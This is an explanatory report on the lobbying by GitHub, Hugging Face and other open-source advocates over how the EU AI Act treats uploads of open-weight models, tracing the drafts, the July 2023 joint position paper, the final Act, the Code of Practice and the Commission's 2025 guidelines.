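# Hugging Face, GitHub and open-source advocates on the EU AI Act and open-weight release

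## How repository uploads became a legal question, 2021 to April 2023

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, amended it and adopted it in 2024. The Act follows the pattern of EU product-safety law, under which whoever puts a product on the market must first make sure that it meets the rules. This approach suits a company selling a medical device that contains AI, but it is a poorer fit for the common practice among AI researchers of uploading trained models to public websites for anyone to copy. GitHub and Hugging Face run the best-known of these sites. From October 2022 GitHub, and later Hugging Face and several open-source advocates, pressed EU lawmakers not to treat such uploads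 as the sale of a product. Their campaign led to a joint position paper in July 2023.

### Uploads, hosted services and the two companies

Training a model sets the values of its parameters, often billions of numbers. The files holding these numbers make up most of what a developer uploads to a repository, a public site that also holds code and data. The upload usually also includes a program for loading the model, a short description (a "model card") and a licence. A model whose trained parameters anyone can download is an open-weight model, whatever the licence allows. Downloaders can run it on their own machines, train it further on new data (fine-tuning) and publish the result. The original developer cannot recall the copies or see how people use them.

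A hosted model stays on a company's servers. Users send it requests through a website or an API, which lets one program call another, and the company can log the requests, refuse some of them or cut off a customer. Hosting therefore makes it far easier to comply with rules that require a maker to monitor its product after release.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, counted 83 million developers worldwide and more than 22 million in Europe in its position paper, GitHub's *EU AI Act* (2022). Hugging Face has offices in France and the United States, the largest in Paris. It specialises in AI, and developers use its site to share models, datasets and applications. It has also hosted large collaborations such as BigScience, which built the language model BLOOM. Both companies have a commercial interest in how the law treats uploaders, because a repository becomes more useful as people upload more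 to it. A rule that deterred uploaders would hurt both businesses, even if it placed no duty on the sites themselves.

### "Commercial activity" and "free of charge"

Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) sets out the 2021 proposal beside the later versions in a table. The 2021 text defines a provider as a person or body that builds an AI system, or commissions one, in order to place it on the market or put it into service under its own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". Placing a system on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Making available means any supply for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays.

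The proposal's definition expressly covers free supply, so uploading a model without charging for it is no defence. But the supply must be part of a commercial activity, a term the proposal did not define. A doctoral student who uploads a thesis project is probably outside the definition, while a large company that gives a model away to draw developers towards its paid products is probably inside it. Many releases fall between these cases, such as a model given away by a start-up that sells advice on it, or one that a non-profit trains on computers lent by a company. The final law kept both parts of this definition and applied them to models as well as systems, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains.

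### From the 2021 proposal to the Council's text

In 2021 the ambiguity mattered little, because the proposal regulated AI systems according to their use. Its heavy requirements applied to "high-risk" systems, and whether a system was high-risk depended largely on the purpose its provider intended. A model that can translate, summarise and answer questions has no single intended purpose. In *How will the AI Act deal with open source AI systems* (January 2023), Open Future, a think tank on digital commons, read the proposal as leaving out multi-purpose systems unless they could be used in high-risk systems, and as making no distinction between open and closed development.

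The burden fell instead on whoever gave the model a purpose. Mozilla (2022), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, pointed out that a firm adapting or fine-tuning a general-purpose model would have had to take on all of the provider's responsibilities. This favoured the original developer over small companies, which would have had to answer for models they had not built.

The governments first proposed to make the gap explicit. The Council of the EU's compromise draft of 29 November 2021, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added an article under which placing a general-purpose system on the market would not trigger any of the Act's requirements.

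Six months later the French presidency of the Council replaced that article. The new version, in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022) of 13 May, defined a general-purpose AI system by the functions its provider intended, such as image recognition or translation, however the system reached the market, "including as open source software". If such a system might be used as a high-risk system or a component of one, its provider would have to meet requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, information for users, and accuracy and security. The provider would also have to carry out an internal conformity assessment, monitor the system after release, keep the documentation for ten years and help companies that built high-risk products on it. Article 4a(2) applied these obligations even to a pre-trained model that the user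 would fine-tune. Developers who uploaded such a model to a repository now had reason to ask whether doing so made them providers.

The text exempted micro, small and medium-sized enterprises, as well as providers who in good faith explicitly ruled out high-risk uses in the accompanying documents. These exemptions would have spared many small developers, which weakens the impression that the text was aimed at hobbyists. But they were not made for open source. It is unclear whether a loose group of volunteers counts as an "enterprise", and a provider with good reason to expect misuse could not rely on the second exemption. Open Future thought that some open licences with use restrictions might meet its conditions, but doubted that anyone could enforce those licences.

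A Czech presidency draft of September 2022 then left the Commission to decide later, in implementing acts, how the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, so developers knew that duties were coming but not what they would be. Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act* reports that these provisions were unchanged when the governments adopted their position on 6 December. GitHub's chief legal officer, Shelley McKinley (2023), later observed that this was one week after the launch of ChatGPT.

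According to Open Future, a broad coalition of civil society organisations argued that the Act had to cover these models to protect people from high-risk uses. A hospital or an employer that builds on someone else's model may be unable to find out what data went into it. Exempting everything under an open licence would also reward companies for choosing such a licence to escape the rules.

### GitHub's paper of October 2022

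GitHub responded to the Czech draft on 20 October 2022 with a position paper that describes AI software as a stack of six layers. The bottom layer consists of infrastructure tools that spread training over many processors. The second is the choice of algorithm, and the third is the tools for training and evaluation. The fourth is the model that training produces. The fifth is a serving layer that runs the model, on a local machine or remotely through an API, and the sixth is an interface that lets people use it. GitHub argued that the Act concerns AI systems put into service and that code from any single layer is not such a system, since even a model alone is "insufficient to put an AI system into service".

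The argument is technically correct, because a file of parameters produces nothing until a program loads it. Lawmakers later accepted this point. Under *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system, though the final law also placed duties on providers of general-purpose models. The argument is a weaker reason to leave models unregulated, because the missing components are generic and mostly free. Several of the paper's own examples are open-source tools that anyone can download. The easier these components are for others to add, the less it matters that the developer left them out.

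GitHub then made five recommendations. It asked for new wording in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's binding articles, to clarify that code and pre-trained models "incapable of producing outputs directly" are not AI systems. It cited Recital 60 of the 2021 proposal, which it read as already saying that suppliers of software and pre-trained models do not make an AI system available on the market. The recital, which the paper quotes in a footnote, is less favourable to those suppliers than GitHub's reading. It lists them as third parties, separate from providers, who should cooperate with providers and with the authorities. GitHub's redraft would have limited this expectation to commercial suppliers and made it proportionate to risk.

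The paper also proposed that the Act's exemption for research and development cover the sharing of open-source code and models. It argued that fine-tuning is itself development, so a model awaiting fine-tuning is unfinished, and that Article 4a(2) should therefore be deleted. On open source in general, the paper cited two other Commission proposals, on the security of digital products and on liability for defective ones, which both excluded free software supplied outside a commercial activity. It argued that the AI Act should do the same and drop the words "including as open source software".

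The remaining request concerned GitHub itself. Under the Act, a distributor is anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes an AI system available on the EU market. Distributors of high-risk systems must carry out checks before passing them on. GitHub asked lawmakers to confirm that platforms for sharing open-source software are not distributors, and compared itself to a logistics company that only carries parts between businesses. The paper presents this as a clarification for the benefit of developers, but it protects GitHub from having to vet what its users upload. The request is not unreasonable, since a site with tens of millions of users could hardly examine every file and might stop hosting models if it had to. But the logistics comparison understates GitHub's role somewhat, because a repository also displays its contents and helps visitors search them.

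GitHub asked for a partial exemption. It worked from an opinion of the Parliament's legal affairs committee that kept open-source AI systems outside the Act until someone put them into service or supplied them for payment, including payment for support. GitHub's edits covered high-risk uses even when no one paid, to avoid what it called a "perverse incentive" to open-source a system just to avoid regulation. But the developers of an open component would have no duty to collaborate with a company that built a regulated product on it.

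Other advocates of openness disagreed on this last point. Mozilla proposed exempting non-commercial open-source models only if their developers gave companies building on the models the information they would need to comply, and Open Future preferred that proposal to both the Council's and the committee's versions. Creative Commons, which publishes the standard free licences for text and images, similarly argued in *As European Council Adopts AI Act Position, Questions Remain on GPAI* (2022) that open-source developers should supply information to downstream users but should not be expected to control what those users do. This seems the better answer to the civil society objection, because developers can document how they trained a model but cannot police its use.

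### Dohmke in Brussels

GitHub's chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, made the case in person at the EU Open Source Policy Summit on 3 February 2023. In *Europe’s chance to be a leader in the age of AI*, he made a broader argument than the paper had, saying that "open source developers should be exempt from the AI Act" and that the burden should fall on "entities shipping products". He told the audience that open-source developers are often volunteers with second jobs and no compliance department. He also promoted GitHub Copilot, his company's AI coding assistant.

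Dohmke's main example does not fit that description very well. Researchers at a Munich university developed Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with support from a German non-profit, an open-source collaborative and two companies, and by his own figure its training cost more than 500,000 euros. Volunteers improved it afterwards. He added that anyone could have it running "in seconds right on GitHub", which seems to conflict with the claim that a model is a long way from being a system.

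### The April 2023 letter

By spring the Parliament was drafting an exemption. Eight organisations sent four of its members a letter, *AI Act open source exemption* (2023), ahead of a vote planned for 26 April. They were GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, LAION, OpenForum Europe, Wikimedia, Creative Commons and Open Future. EleutherAI is a non-profit that trains language models and publishes them for study. LAION, founded in Hamburg, is known for a very large open dataset of captioned images. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* later presented the letter as continuing the company's recommendations and Dohmke's speech.

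The letter reproduces the draft as of 23 March, which already included much of what the signatories wanted. The Act would not apply to free and open-source AI components (software, models and data) unless a provider placed them on the market or put them into service as part of a system that was high-risk, prohibited or subject to special transparency duties. A recital stated that making a component available "on an open repository" did not count as placing it on the market. Developers would have no obligations to companies that used their components, and model cards would be encouraged but not required. Creative Commons and Open Future signed the letter, although both had earlier favoured an exemption with disclosure requirements.

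The recital also listed what might make a release commercial: a price for the component, paid technical support, certain uses of personal data, or a software platform "through which the provider monetises other services". The Commission's proposal on the security of digital products contains nearly the same list. A company that publishes its own models on a platform where it also sells services would have had to consider the last item.

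The signatories wanted to strike one sentence of the binding text that denied the exemption to "fundamental general purpose AI models". A separate Article 28b would have covered these models. The recital on repositories offered limited protection, because a recital helps courts to interpret an article but cannot override it. The signatories wrote that EleutherAI would have to spend its time on conformity assessment even though it releases models for others to examine and does not deploy them.

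The letter's example of the scale was an EleutherAI research project that had released 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved during training, and a series of them lets researchers follow how the model changes as it learns. Registering each checkpoint would mean 154 × 16 = 2,464 entries in the EU database, which is the basis for the letter's figure of nearly 2,500.

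That total of 2,464 is an upper bound, since it assumes that each checkpoint counts as a separate model. If an authority registered each of the 16 models once and treated the checkpoints as versions of it, the total would be 16. The letter cites no rule for counting either way, and it does not estimate the work each registration would take, which might be slight for near-identical entries. The example does show a gap in rules written for finished products, which need to specify when a research model with 154 checkpoints counts as one model and when it counts as many.

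The Parliament kept the sentence in the position it adopted on 14 June 2023. Under that position, according to the Council of the EU's table, the exemption "shall not apply to foundation models", the new name for the same broad class.

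## The joint position paper of July 2023

The Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its public file on the law, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on a final text in talks known as the trilogue. On 26 July 2023, six of the eight organisations behind the April letter addressed a longer paper to them, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. The six were Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future. In April they had wanted the open-source exemption to cover foundation models as well, but they now accepted that open foundation models should carry some duties and set out which ones.

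### The case for openness

The signatories argued that outsiders can examine an open model and find its faults, which makes AI safer and its makers more accountable. They also argued that open models spare newcomers the cost of training their own, so smaller firms can compete with large ones. They added that openness does not guarantee good outcomes, and that AI also needs standards, oversight and clear liability for harm.

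The signatories' best evidence that outside scrutiny is useful is Lensa, an app that turns users' photos into glamorous portraits. A reporter found that it produced sexualised images of women. Lensa used Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on LAION-5B, LAION's open dataset of captioned images. Anyone could search the dataset, so the reporter was able to find specific images in it that encouraged this behaviour. The signatories wrote that proprietary image generators have similar biases, but that outsiders cannot look for the cause.

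The example depends on public training data. With only the model's weights, the reporter could have reproduced the bias but could hardly have traced it to particular images. The signatories similarly argued that source code is usually enough to explain ordinary software, while understanding an AI system also requires knowing how its developers trained it. The premise therefore supports projects that publish their data and code much better than companies that publish only weights.

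EleutherAI and BigScience published their training data. EleutherAI's Pythia project includes models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with each size trained on two datasets and 154 checkpoints per model. The models were trained on their data in the same order, so researchers can study how a model comes to reproduce passages from its training data, or how bias in the data relates to bias in the output. BigScience, a year-long workshop of more than 1,200 researchers in over 30 working groups, released BLOOM with a search engine for its training data, which lets users check for private information or for test questions the model was trained on.

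These projects are less convincing as evidence about competition. EleutherAI relied on grants of computing time, and BigScience used Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. They show that a loose collaboration can train a large model if someone lends it the machines. The signatories called such models competitive with private ones, though The Decoder, an AI news site, judged that open models still performed worse. The argument is stronger for adaptation, since fine-tuning costs a small fraction of the original training. Other developers had already fine-tuned EleutherAI's models for Spanish and German.

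The paper also gives figures for the two repositories. GitHub hosted nearly 1.8 million machine-learning projects. Of its 20 most popular generative AI projects, nine belonged to individuals, nine to academic organisations and start-ups, and two to large technology companies. Hugging Face hosted over 250,000 models, 50,000 datasets and 50,000 demos, which are web pages where visitors can try a model. Both companies gain from this activity, and Hugging Face credited its success to its "community of developers" in its post on the paper, *AI Policy @🤗*.

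The signatories estimated that several hundred open models on Hugging Face, well under one per cent of the total, met the Parliament's definition of a foundation model. Taking foundation models out of the exemption would have left most uploads unaffected, but it would have affected the models that many other developers build on. The number could also have been higher if fine-tuned versions were counted. Stability AI's *The AI Act should promote grassroots innovation in open models*, a set of amendments from a company that releases such models, criticised the draft for treating a fine-tuned version in the same way as a new base model.

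### Principles from software law

Much of the legal argument rests on how the EU treats open-source software. The 2019 Copyright Directive exempted open-source development platforms from filtering uploads. In Tech Brew's *Open-source stakeholders want EU AI Act edit access* (2023), Peter Cihon, a senior policy manager at GitHub, called that directive a "wake-up call" for open-source developers. The signatories also cited two proposals still under negotiation, the Cyber Resilience Act and a new Product Liability Directive, which GitHub had cited in 2022.

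The signatories drew three principles from the drafts of these two laws. Supplying open-source software outside a commercial transaction is exempt, even when the software is ready to run, so a non-profit may offer the public a working application. Developing it is exempt no matter who does it, including programmers employed by companies, and hosting it does not make a public repository a distributor. If a manufacturer builds an open component into a product, the manufacturer is responsible for compliance, and the component's developers do not have to help. GitHub feared that the AI Act would instead regulate such developers "as if they are commercial products or deployed AI systems".

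The last principle does not transfer well from software to models. A manufacturer can read the source code of an open component and test it, but a company that builds on a model needs to know what went into its training, and often only the original developer can provide that information. The signatories seem to have recognised this, because they later accepted a duty to write documentation for such companies.

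### What the Parliament had adopted

Three recitals in the Parliament's position gave the signatories most of what they wanted. They were similar to those in the draft that the April letter had quoted. Recital 12a exempted free and open-source components, and Recital 12c freed their developers from duties towards companies that used the components. Under Recital 12b, neither developing a component jointly nor uploading it to a repository would count as placing it on the market or putting it into service. Recital 12b also listed what could still make a release commercial, with an exception for prices charged between very small firms.

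The binding articles in the official text contained a narrower exemption (European Parliament, 2024). Article 2(5e) repeated the exemption but excluded foundation models from it. Article 28b listed the duties of foundation model providers and applied them even to models "provided under free and open source licences".

A developer might have argued that these duties began only when a model reached the market or entered service, and that under Recital 12b uploading a model did not count as either. Stability AI pointed out that nothing in the binding text confirmed this reading, so a volunteer group would have taken a considerable risk by relying on the recital.

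Article 2(5d) exempted research and development before release, but not "testing in real world conditions". The signatories thought that this could include public demos, which researchers use to let outsiders look for weaknesses in a model. The Act's ordinary rules would have applied to real-world tests, but Tech Brew incorrectly described the provision as a proposed ban on them.

### The objections to Article 28b

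The signatories believed that policymakers had written Article 28b with commercial services in mind. A company that sells access to a model through an API has usually fine-tuned it to hold conversations and surrounded it with other software. EleutherAI, LAION and BigScience, by contrast, released research models intended for others to adapt before use. Cihon told VentureBeat that policymakers had concentrated on the API model, which "doesn't really apply in the context of open source".

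According to the paper, the biggest obstacle was the quality management system required by Article 28b(2)(f), a set of documented procedures for checking that work meets the rules. Such a system normally requires a final product, which determines the standards to meet, and staff who understand both the law and the technology. A volunteer group working on a research model has no such product and cannot pay for the staff. The objection is convincing, although the signatories did not mention that the article gave providers "the possibility to experiment" in meeting the requirement.

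Article 28b(2)(a) required providers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, using methods such as involving independent experts. The signatories feared that this might oblige volunteers to hire outside auditors they could not afford, and argued that anyone could already examine an open model. *Will the EU AI Act be the death of open source?* (Morrison, 2023) likewise stated that the legislation mandated third-party auditing. But the words "such as" make involving outside experts only one possible method, and Recital 60h acknowledged that auditing methods for these models were "still under development". The signatories' argument about open models is also weak, because experts who can examine a model may not do so.

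Article 28b(2)(d) would have required providers to design models so that their energy use could be measured and logged, though only after the relevant technical standards were published. Collaborative projects usually train on someone else's computers, and only the owner can measure the consumption accurately. EleutherAI added in its own post that cloud providers regard some of the information as proprietary. But it also observed that almost everyone who trains large models rents hardware, so the difficulty is hardly specific to open source. It is a better argument for placing the duty on the owners of the hardware.

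Article 28b(3) required providers to keep technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years. EleutherAI was a volunteer group for nearly three years before it became a legal entity, and the members of such a group may stop working together long before ten years have passed. A repository could store the files for that long, but it was unclear who would answer to the authorities for them.

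EleutherAI went further than the joint paper and wrote that it could not repeat a project like Pythia under the Parliament's text. It counted over 5,000 model variations and checkpoints, each needing its own documentation, testing and reporting. The April letter had counted nearly 2,500 for the same project, and EleutherAI did not explain the difference. Both figures treat every checkpoint as a separate model. EleutherAI also promised to comply with the final law as best it could and to publish its compliance costs, for which neither side of the debate had a figure.

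Some evidence already existed on how close open developers were to complying. In *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) scored ten providers out of 48 points on twelve of the Parliament's requirements. BLOOM came first with 36 and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX second with 29. Google's PaLM 2 received 27, OpenAI's GPT-4 25 and Meta's LLaMA 21, as Tech Brew (2023) reported.

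These scores support the signatories' claim that open projects already did much of what the law would require. They also weaken the claim that volunteers could not meet the rules, since EleutherAI had trained GPT-NeoX before it became a legal entity. Open models did better on transparency, but closed models did better on reducing risks, according to Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023).

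### The five recommendations

The signatories wrote their recommendations as changes to the Parliament's position, which was the most recent and the most detailed on components. They first asked for a definition of "AI component", a term the Parliament had used but not defined. They also supported its plan for an AI Office to coordinate national regulators, and wanted open-source developers to have a voice there. On research, they proposed combining the Council's broad exemption with an amended Article 2(5d) that allowed limited testing in real-world conditions. They acknowledged that the Parliament was trying to close a loophole, but did not say how large or how long a limited test could be, so a company could call almost any free chatbot a demo.

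Their second recommendation was that developing open-source components together and sharing them on repositories such as GitHub and Hugging Face should not count as commercial activity, placing on the market or putting into service. Nor should it trigger Article 28, under which the developer of a foundation model could owe documentation and technical help to a company that built the model into a high-risk system. This would have given the promise in Recital 12b a firmer legal basis. The final Act is narrower. Under its Recital 103, making components available on repositories "should not, in itself, constitute a monetisation".

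The fifth recommendation divided the duties in Article 28b into two tiers. A baseline would apply to every foundation model that someone put into service or made available on the market, whatever its licence. It consisted of four provisions:

- Article 28b(2)(a), on identifying and reducing foreseeable risks and documenting those that remain;
- Article 28b(2)(b), on checking the suitability of training data and looking for bias in it;
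- Article 28b(2)(e), on technical documentation and instructions for companies that build on the model;
- Article 28b(4), which required providers of generative models to disclose that content is AI-generated, to build in safeguards against illegal content and to publish a summary of copyrighted training data.

The remaining duties were the quality management system, the energy rules, the ten-year record, registration in the EU database, and the Article 28b(2)(c) requirement for adequate performance, safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life. These would apply only to models made available on the market, or to models put into service above a threshold that the AI Office would set and review. The signatories did not suggest a figure for the threshold.

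The joint paper was not a request for total exemption, as Open Future (2023) and Creative Commons both said in posts that shared its title. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told VentureBeat that "requirements should not preclude open development", which still leaves room for requirements. The baseline went beyond paperwork to include reducing risks and building in safeguards.

The division into tiers does not quite match the signatories' objections. They accepted Article 28b(2)(a) in full, although they had complained that it might require auditors. They moved the duty on safety and cybersecurity to the upper tier without giving a reason. There may be a good one, since a developer cannot keep a model secure throughout its life once other people hold copies. But critics of open release probably cared most about this duty, so the signatories should have justified moving it.

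The second and fifth recommendations together create a more serious problem. Both tiers begin when someone places a model on the market or puts it into service, and the second recommendation would have established that sharing a model on a repository does neither. A non-commercial group that only uploaded a foundation model might then have had no obligations, not even the baseline ones. The signatories probably did not intend that result, given what they said about exemptions, but their wording permits it.

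### Large companies and misuse

Nearly all the paper's examples of hardship concern volunteers, researchers and non-profits. A company that can pay for large-scale training can also pay for a quality management system and keep records for ten years. Stability AI conceded that the duties might be feasible for a developer with "a well-resourced compliance department". The signatories agreed in principle that requirements should reflect a developer's position in the industry.

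Their test for the upper tier, however, was mainly whether a release was commercial, which is hard to judge when a company gives its weights away. Meta had just released the language model Llama 2, free for most users but with a paid licence for the very largest. A company that charged nobody could say it was only sharing components, and the principle that corporate development is exempt would have helped its case. Stability AI proposed a clearer test, under which authorities would also consider the developer's contracts, its partnerships and its "present or future financial interests" in the release. That test would cover most large companies but not a doctoral student.

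In the Lensa case, outsiders found a fault after the public had begun using the product. Such scrutiny helps developers who want to fix a model, but it does not stop someone who has downloaded it to cause harm. Creative Commons admitted in its post that open-source AI can make harmful uses "more accessible to more people".

Ryan Carrier, chief executive of the certification body ForHumanity, told Tech Monitor that open source was an "excuse to take no responsibility and no accountability". Carrier argued that a company with legal duties cannot rely on a tool whose makers offer no warranties and accept no liability. He said someone would have to evaluate each open model and take responsibility for it before businesses could use it. ForHumanity stood to benefit from such a requirement. Adam Leon Smith of BCS, the British professional body for computing, took the opposite view and told Tech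 Monitor that regulation should focus on how people use AI, "not the creation of it".

The paper answers Carrier with the third principle from software law, that whoever builds an open model into a product is responsible for the product. This works well for businesses, particularly with the baseline's documentation, because a hospital or an employer would know whom to hold responsible and the product's maker would have the information it needed. It does not work when someone privately runs a downloaded model to produce fraudulent messages or abusive images, because there is no product maker and the offender is unlikely to carry out a conformity assessment. Only the baseline's duties to reduce risks and build in safeguards could limit such misuse, and a downloader can often remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it.

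## What the law and the Commission decided, December 2023 to July 2025

Negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. A chapter on general-purpose AI models replaced Article 28b. The Act placed fewer duties on providers of open models below the level of systemic risk than the signatories of the July 2023 paper had offered to accept. However, it dropped the Parliament's wording on repositories, which had favored the signatories.

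| Request of July 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Define "AI component" | Recital 103 lists what open-source components include, but the binding definitions do not cover the term |
| Sharing components on a repository is not placing them on the market | Under Recital 103, sharing them is not in itself "monetisation" |
| An AI Office in which open-source developers have a voice | The Commission set up the AI Office in January 2024, and open-source organisations took part in drafting the Code of Practice |
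| A research exemption that allows limited real-world testing | Articles 2(6) and 2(8) exempt scientific research and development before release, but not real-world testing |
| Two tiers of duties for foundation models | Basic duties for general-purpose models, with exemptions for open ones, and further duties for models with systemic risk |

### The duties that open models keep

The Act treats open systems and open models separately. Article 2(12), which OpenForum Europe's *Understanding the AI Act & Open Source* (2025) quotes, excludes AI systems under free and open-source licences from the whole Act unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency rules of Article 50. Recital 89 spares the developers of open components from duties towards companies that use those components, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

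General-purpose models have their own rules. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists five duties for their providers:

- keeping technical documentation for the authorities;
- giving documentation to companies that build on the model;
- having a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publishing a summary of the training content;
- appointing a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere.

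Articles 53(2) and 54(6) free open models from the two documentation duties and from the need to appoint a representative. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters and information about its architecture and use. Developers still need a copyright policy and a training summary, because an open licence does not necessarily reveal what data went into a model or how the developer respected copyright (*Recital 104*). The policy must include a way to identify and respect rightsholders' opt-outs from data mining.

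The signatories had offered to accept more obligations than the final Act imposes. Unlike their baseline, the Act does not require the developer of an open model to reduce foreseeable risks or check training data for bias unless the model has systemic risk, and public information on the model's use replaces full documentation. The quality management system no longer applies to models. This is better for small developers than the signatories' own proposal, but worse for a hospital that builds on an open model and wants to know how the developer trained it.

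The exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and misuse. Protection against theft makes little sense for a model that anyone can download, and the Act does not specify how an open developer could comply.

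### From "placing on the market" to "monetisation"

The move from "placing on the market" in the Parliament's Recital 12b to "monetisation" in Recital 103 makes a large difference because placing a model on the market gives its developer duties, while monetisation only determines whether the developer can use the open-source exemptions. The Parliament's wording, had it been binding, would have left the uploader with no duties, whereas the final wording leaves reduced duties. Recital 97 supports this reading because it lists direct download among the ways of placing a model on the market.

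The burden on the signatories depends on the model. EleutherAI publishes its training data and could summarise it without much trouble. A copyright policy is harder for a group with no lawyer. A provider that neglects either duty risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. An uploader can still argue that a release was not a commercial activity.

The new recital did help the signatories in one respect. The draft of March 2023 had treated a release as commercial if the provider used a software platform to monetise "other services", but Recital 103 counts only services related to the AI component. A company that gives away a model and sells something unrelated on the same site should therefore keep the exemption.

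### Hugging Face and the Code of Practice

The Act left much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with contributions from over 1,000 participants. Hugging Face answered the AI Office's first consultation in September 2024 and commented on each of the three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025.

In a December 2024 post summarising its comments on the Code's first draft, Hugging Face generally approved of the transparency measures but wanted more of the information to reach the public and companies that build on models. It objected to requiring each developer to establish its own copyright policy, arguing that open developers are less able to absorb the cost and have to consider many more uses of their work. It proposed common guidance on what an acceptable policy contains. Such guidance would have helped, but the Code's drafters could not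 have removed the requirement, because the Act imposes it.

Hugging Face objected mainly to the first draft's list of six systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated use of AI in research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. It thought the list neglected more likely harms, especially those that companies cause by deploying immature AI in critical settings. It gave the example of faulty AI-written code causing a global outage like the one that followed the failure of CrowdStrike's security software.

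Hugging Face also argued that the list favoured large companies. When scientists have not agreed on how to measure a risk, small teams cannot rely on shared tests. Each developer has to work out its own approach, and a large company can more easily pay for work that looks like compliance. Several categories came from the safety frameworks of the largest developers, who had chosen and defined them without much outside scrutiny. Hugging Face wanted independent researchers to lead the work on risks, with developers supplying the information those researchers needed.

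The third draft, published in March 2025, required developers to assess four risks: cyber offence, "harmful manipulation", "loss of control", and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Hugging Face accepted the first because developers could measure it and describe plausible harms. It called assessing the other three an "impossible challenge" for open developers. It cited a study that found no immediate biological risk from current language models, and described loss of control as "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard.

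These were judgements about the models of early 2025, and a lack of consensus on how to measure a risk is not evidence that the risk is small. Caution also matters more for open-weight models, because a developer cannot withdraw one if a later test reveals a danger. The argument about cost is better, but it concerns few developers, since the AI Office expected only 5 to 15 companies to have models with systemic risk. Hugging Face replied that small teams were increasingly matching the best models by building on open ones. It suggested that the drafters at least move the three disputed risks to a secondary list until the next review, in two years. The final Code kept all four risks and required every provider of a model with systemic risk to assess them.

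Hugging Face had more success on documentation. It had argued that some requirements were redundant for open models without systemic risk, and the third draft exempted those models from the standard format. But it complained that the same draft weakened transparency for other models. Developers would no longer have to tell companies building on these models what was in the training data. Information about energy use, the handling of personal data and certain evaluations would go only to the authorities. The draft also discouraged developers from sharing evaluation results, which the previous draft had encouraged larger companies to do.

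Stronger disclosure rules would have fallen mainly on closed developers, whose models compete with the open ones that Hugging Face hosts. The complaint is still reasonable, because a company that builds on a closed model cannot examine it and depends on what the developer discloses.

### Use restrictions and the final Code

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected to a different part of the early drafts. Its *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU’s new AI rules* recounts that the drafts required developers to adopt an acceptable use policy and prohibit certain uses of their models. The Initiative's definition forbids a licence from discriminating between fields of use, so a developer would have had to choose between following the Code and being open source. The Initiative added that the restrictions were unenforceable, since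 users could ignore or remove them.

The Open Source Initiative raised the problem in the first round of comments. When the second draft did not fix it, the organisation and several allies wrote to the chairs. The third draft made acceptable use policies optional and no longer required open-source developers to prohibit certain uses. The Open Source Initiative credits its own work for these changes. This is plausible, although other organisations were also commenting on the drafts.

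The Commission published the final Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), on 10 July 2025. Its transparency chapter does not apply to open models that meet the conditions of Article 53(2), unless they have systemic risk. The copyright chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025), is slightly stricter than the third draft, which exempted open-source models from the measure against infringing output. It asks open developers to warn users in the documentation that they may not use the model to infringe copyright, but the licence can remain free of restrictions. All signatories must also build in "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against infringing output, though downloaders can often remove them from an open model.

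The complaint about public transparency went unanswered. Signatories need only consider publishing their documentation, and the Code encourages but does not require them to publish a summary of their copyright policy. In *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain, welcomed the treatment of open source but called the lack of public disclosure a "missed opportunity".

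### The Commission's guidelines

The Code describes how to comply with the Act, but not who must comply. The Commission addressed that question in guidelines. It consulted the public on them from 22 April to 22 May 2025, and Hugging Face submitted a response in May. The Commission published the final text, *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), on 18 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

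The guidelines' examples of placing a general-purpose model on the market include uploading it for the first time to "a public catalogue, hub, or repository" for direct download in the EU. This is nearly the opposite of what the signatories had requested. The Commission adds that each case needs its own assessment under the Act's definitions, so the commercial activity condition still applies.

A developer that uploads its model to a repository run by someone else is the model's provider, so Hugging Face and GitHub do not become providers of the models their users upload. The guidelines do not settle GitHub's 2022 question of whether a repository is a distributor of AI systems, but the duties for general-purpose models fall on providers. When several organisations develop a model together, the provider is usually the coordinator, though it may be the group as a whole.

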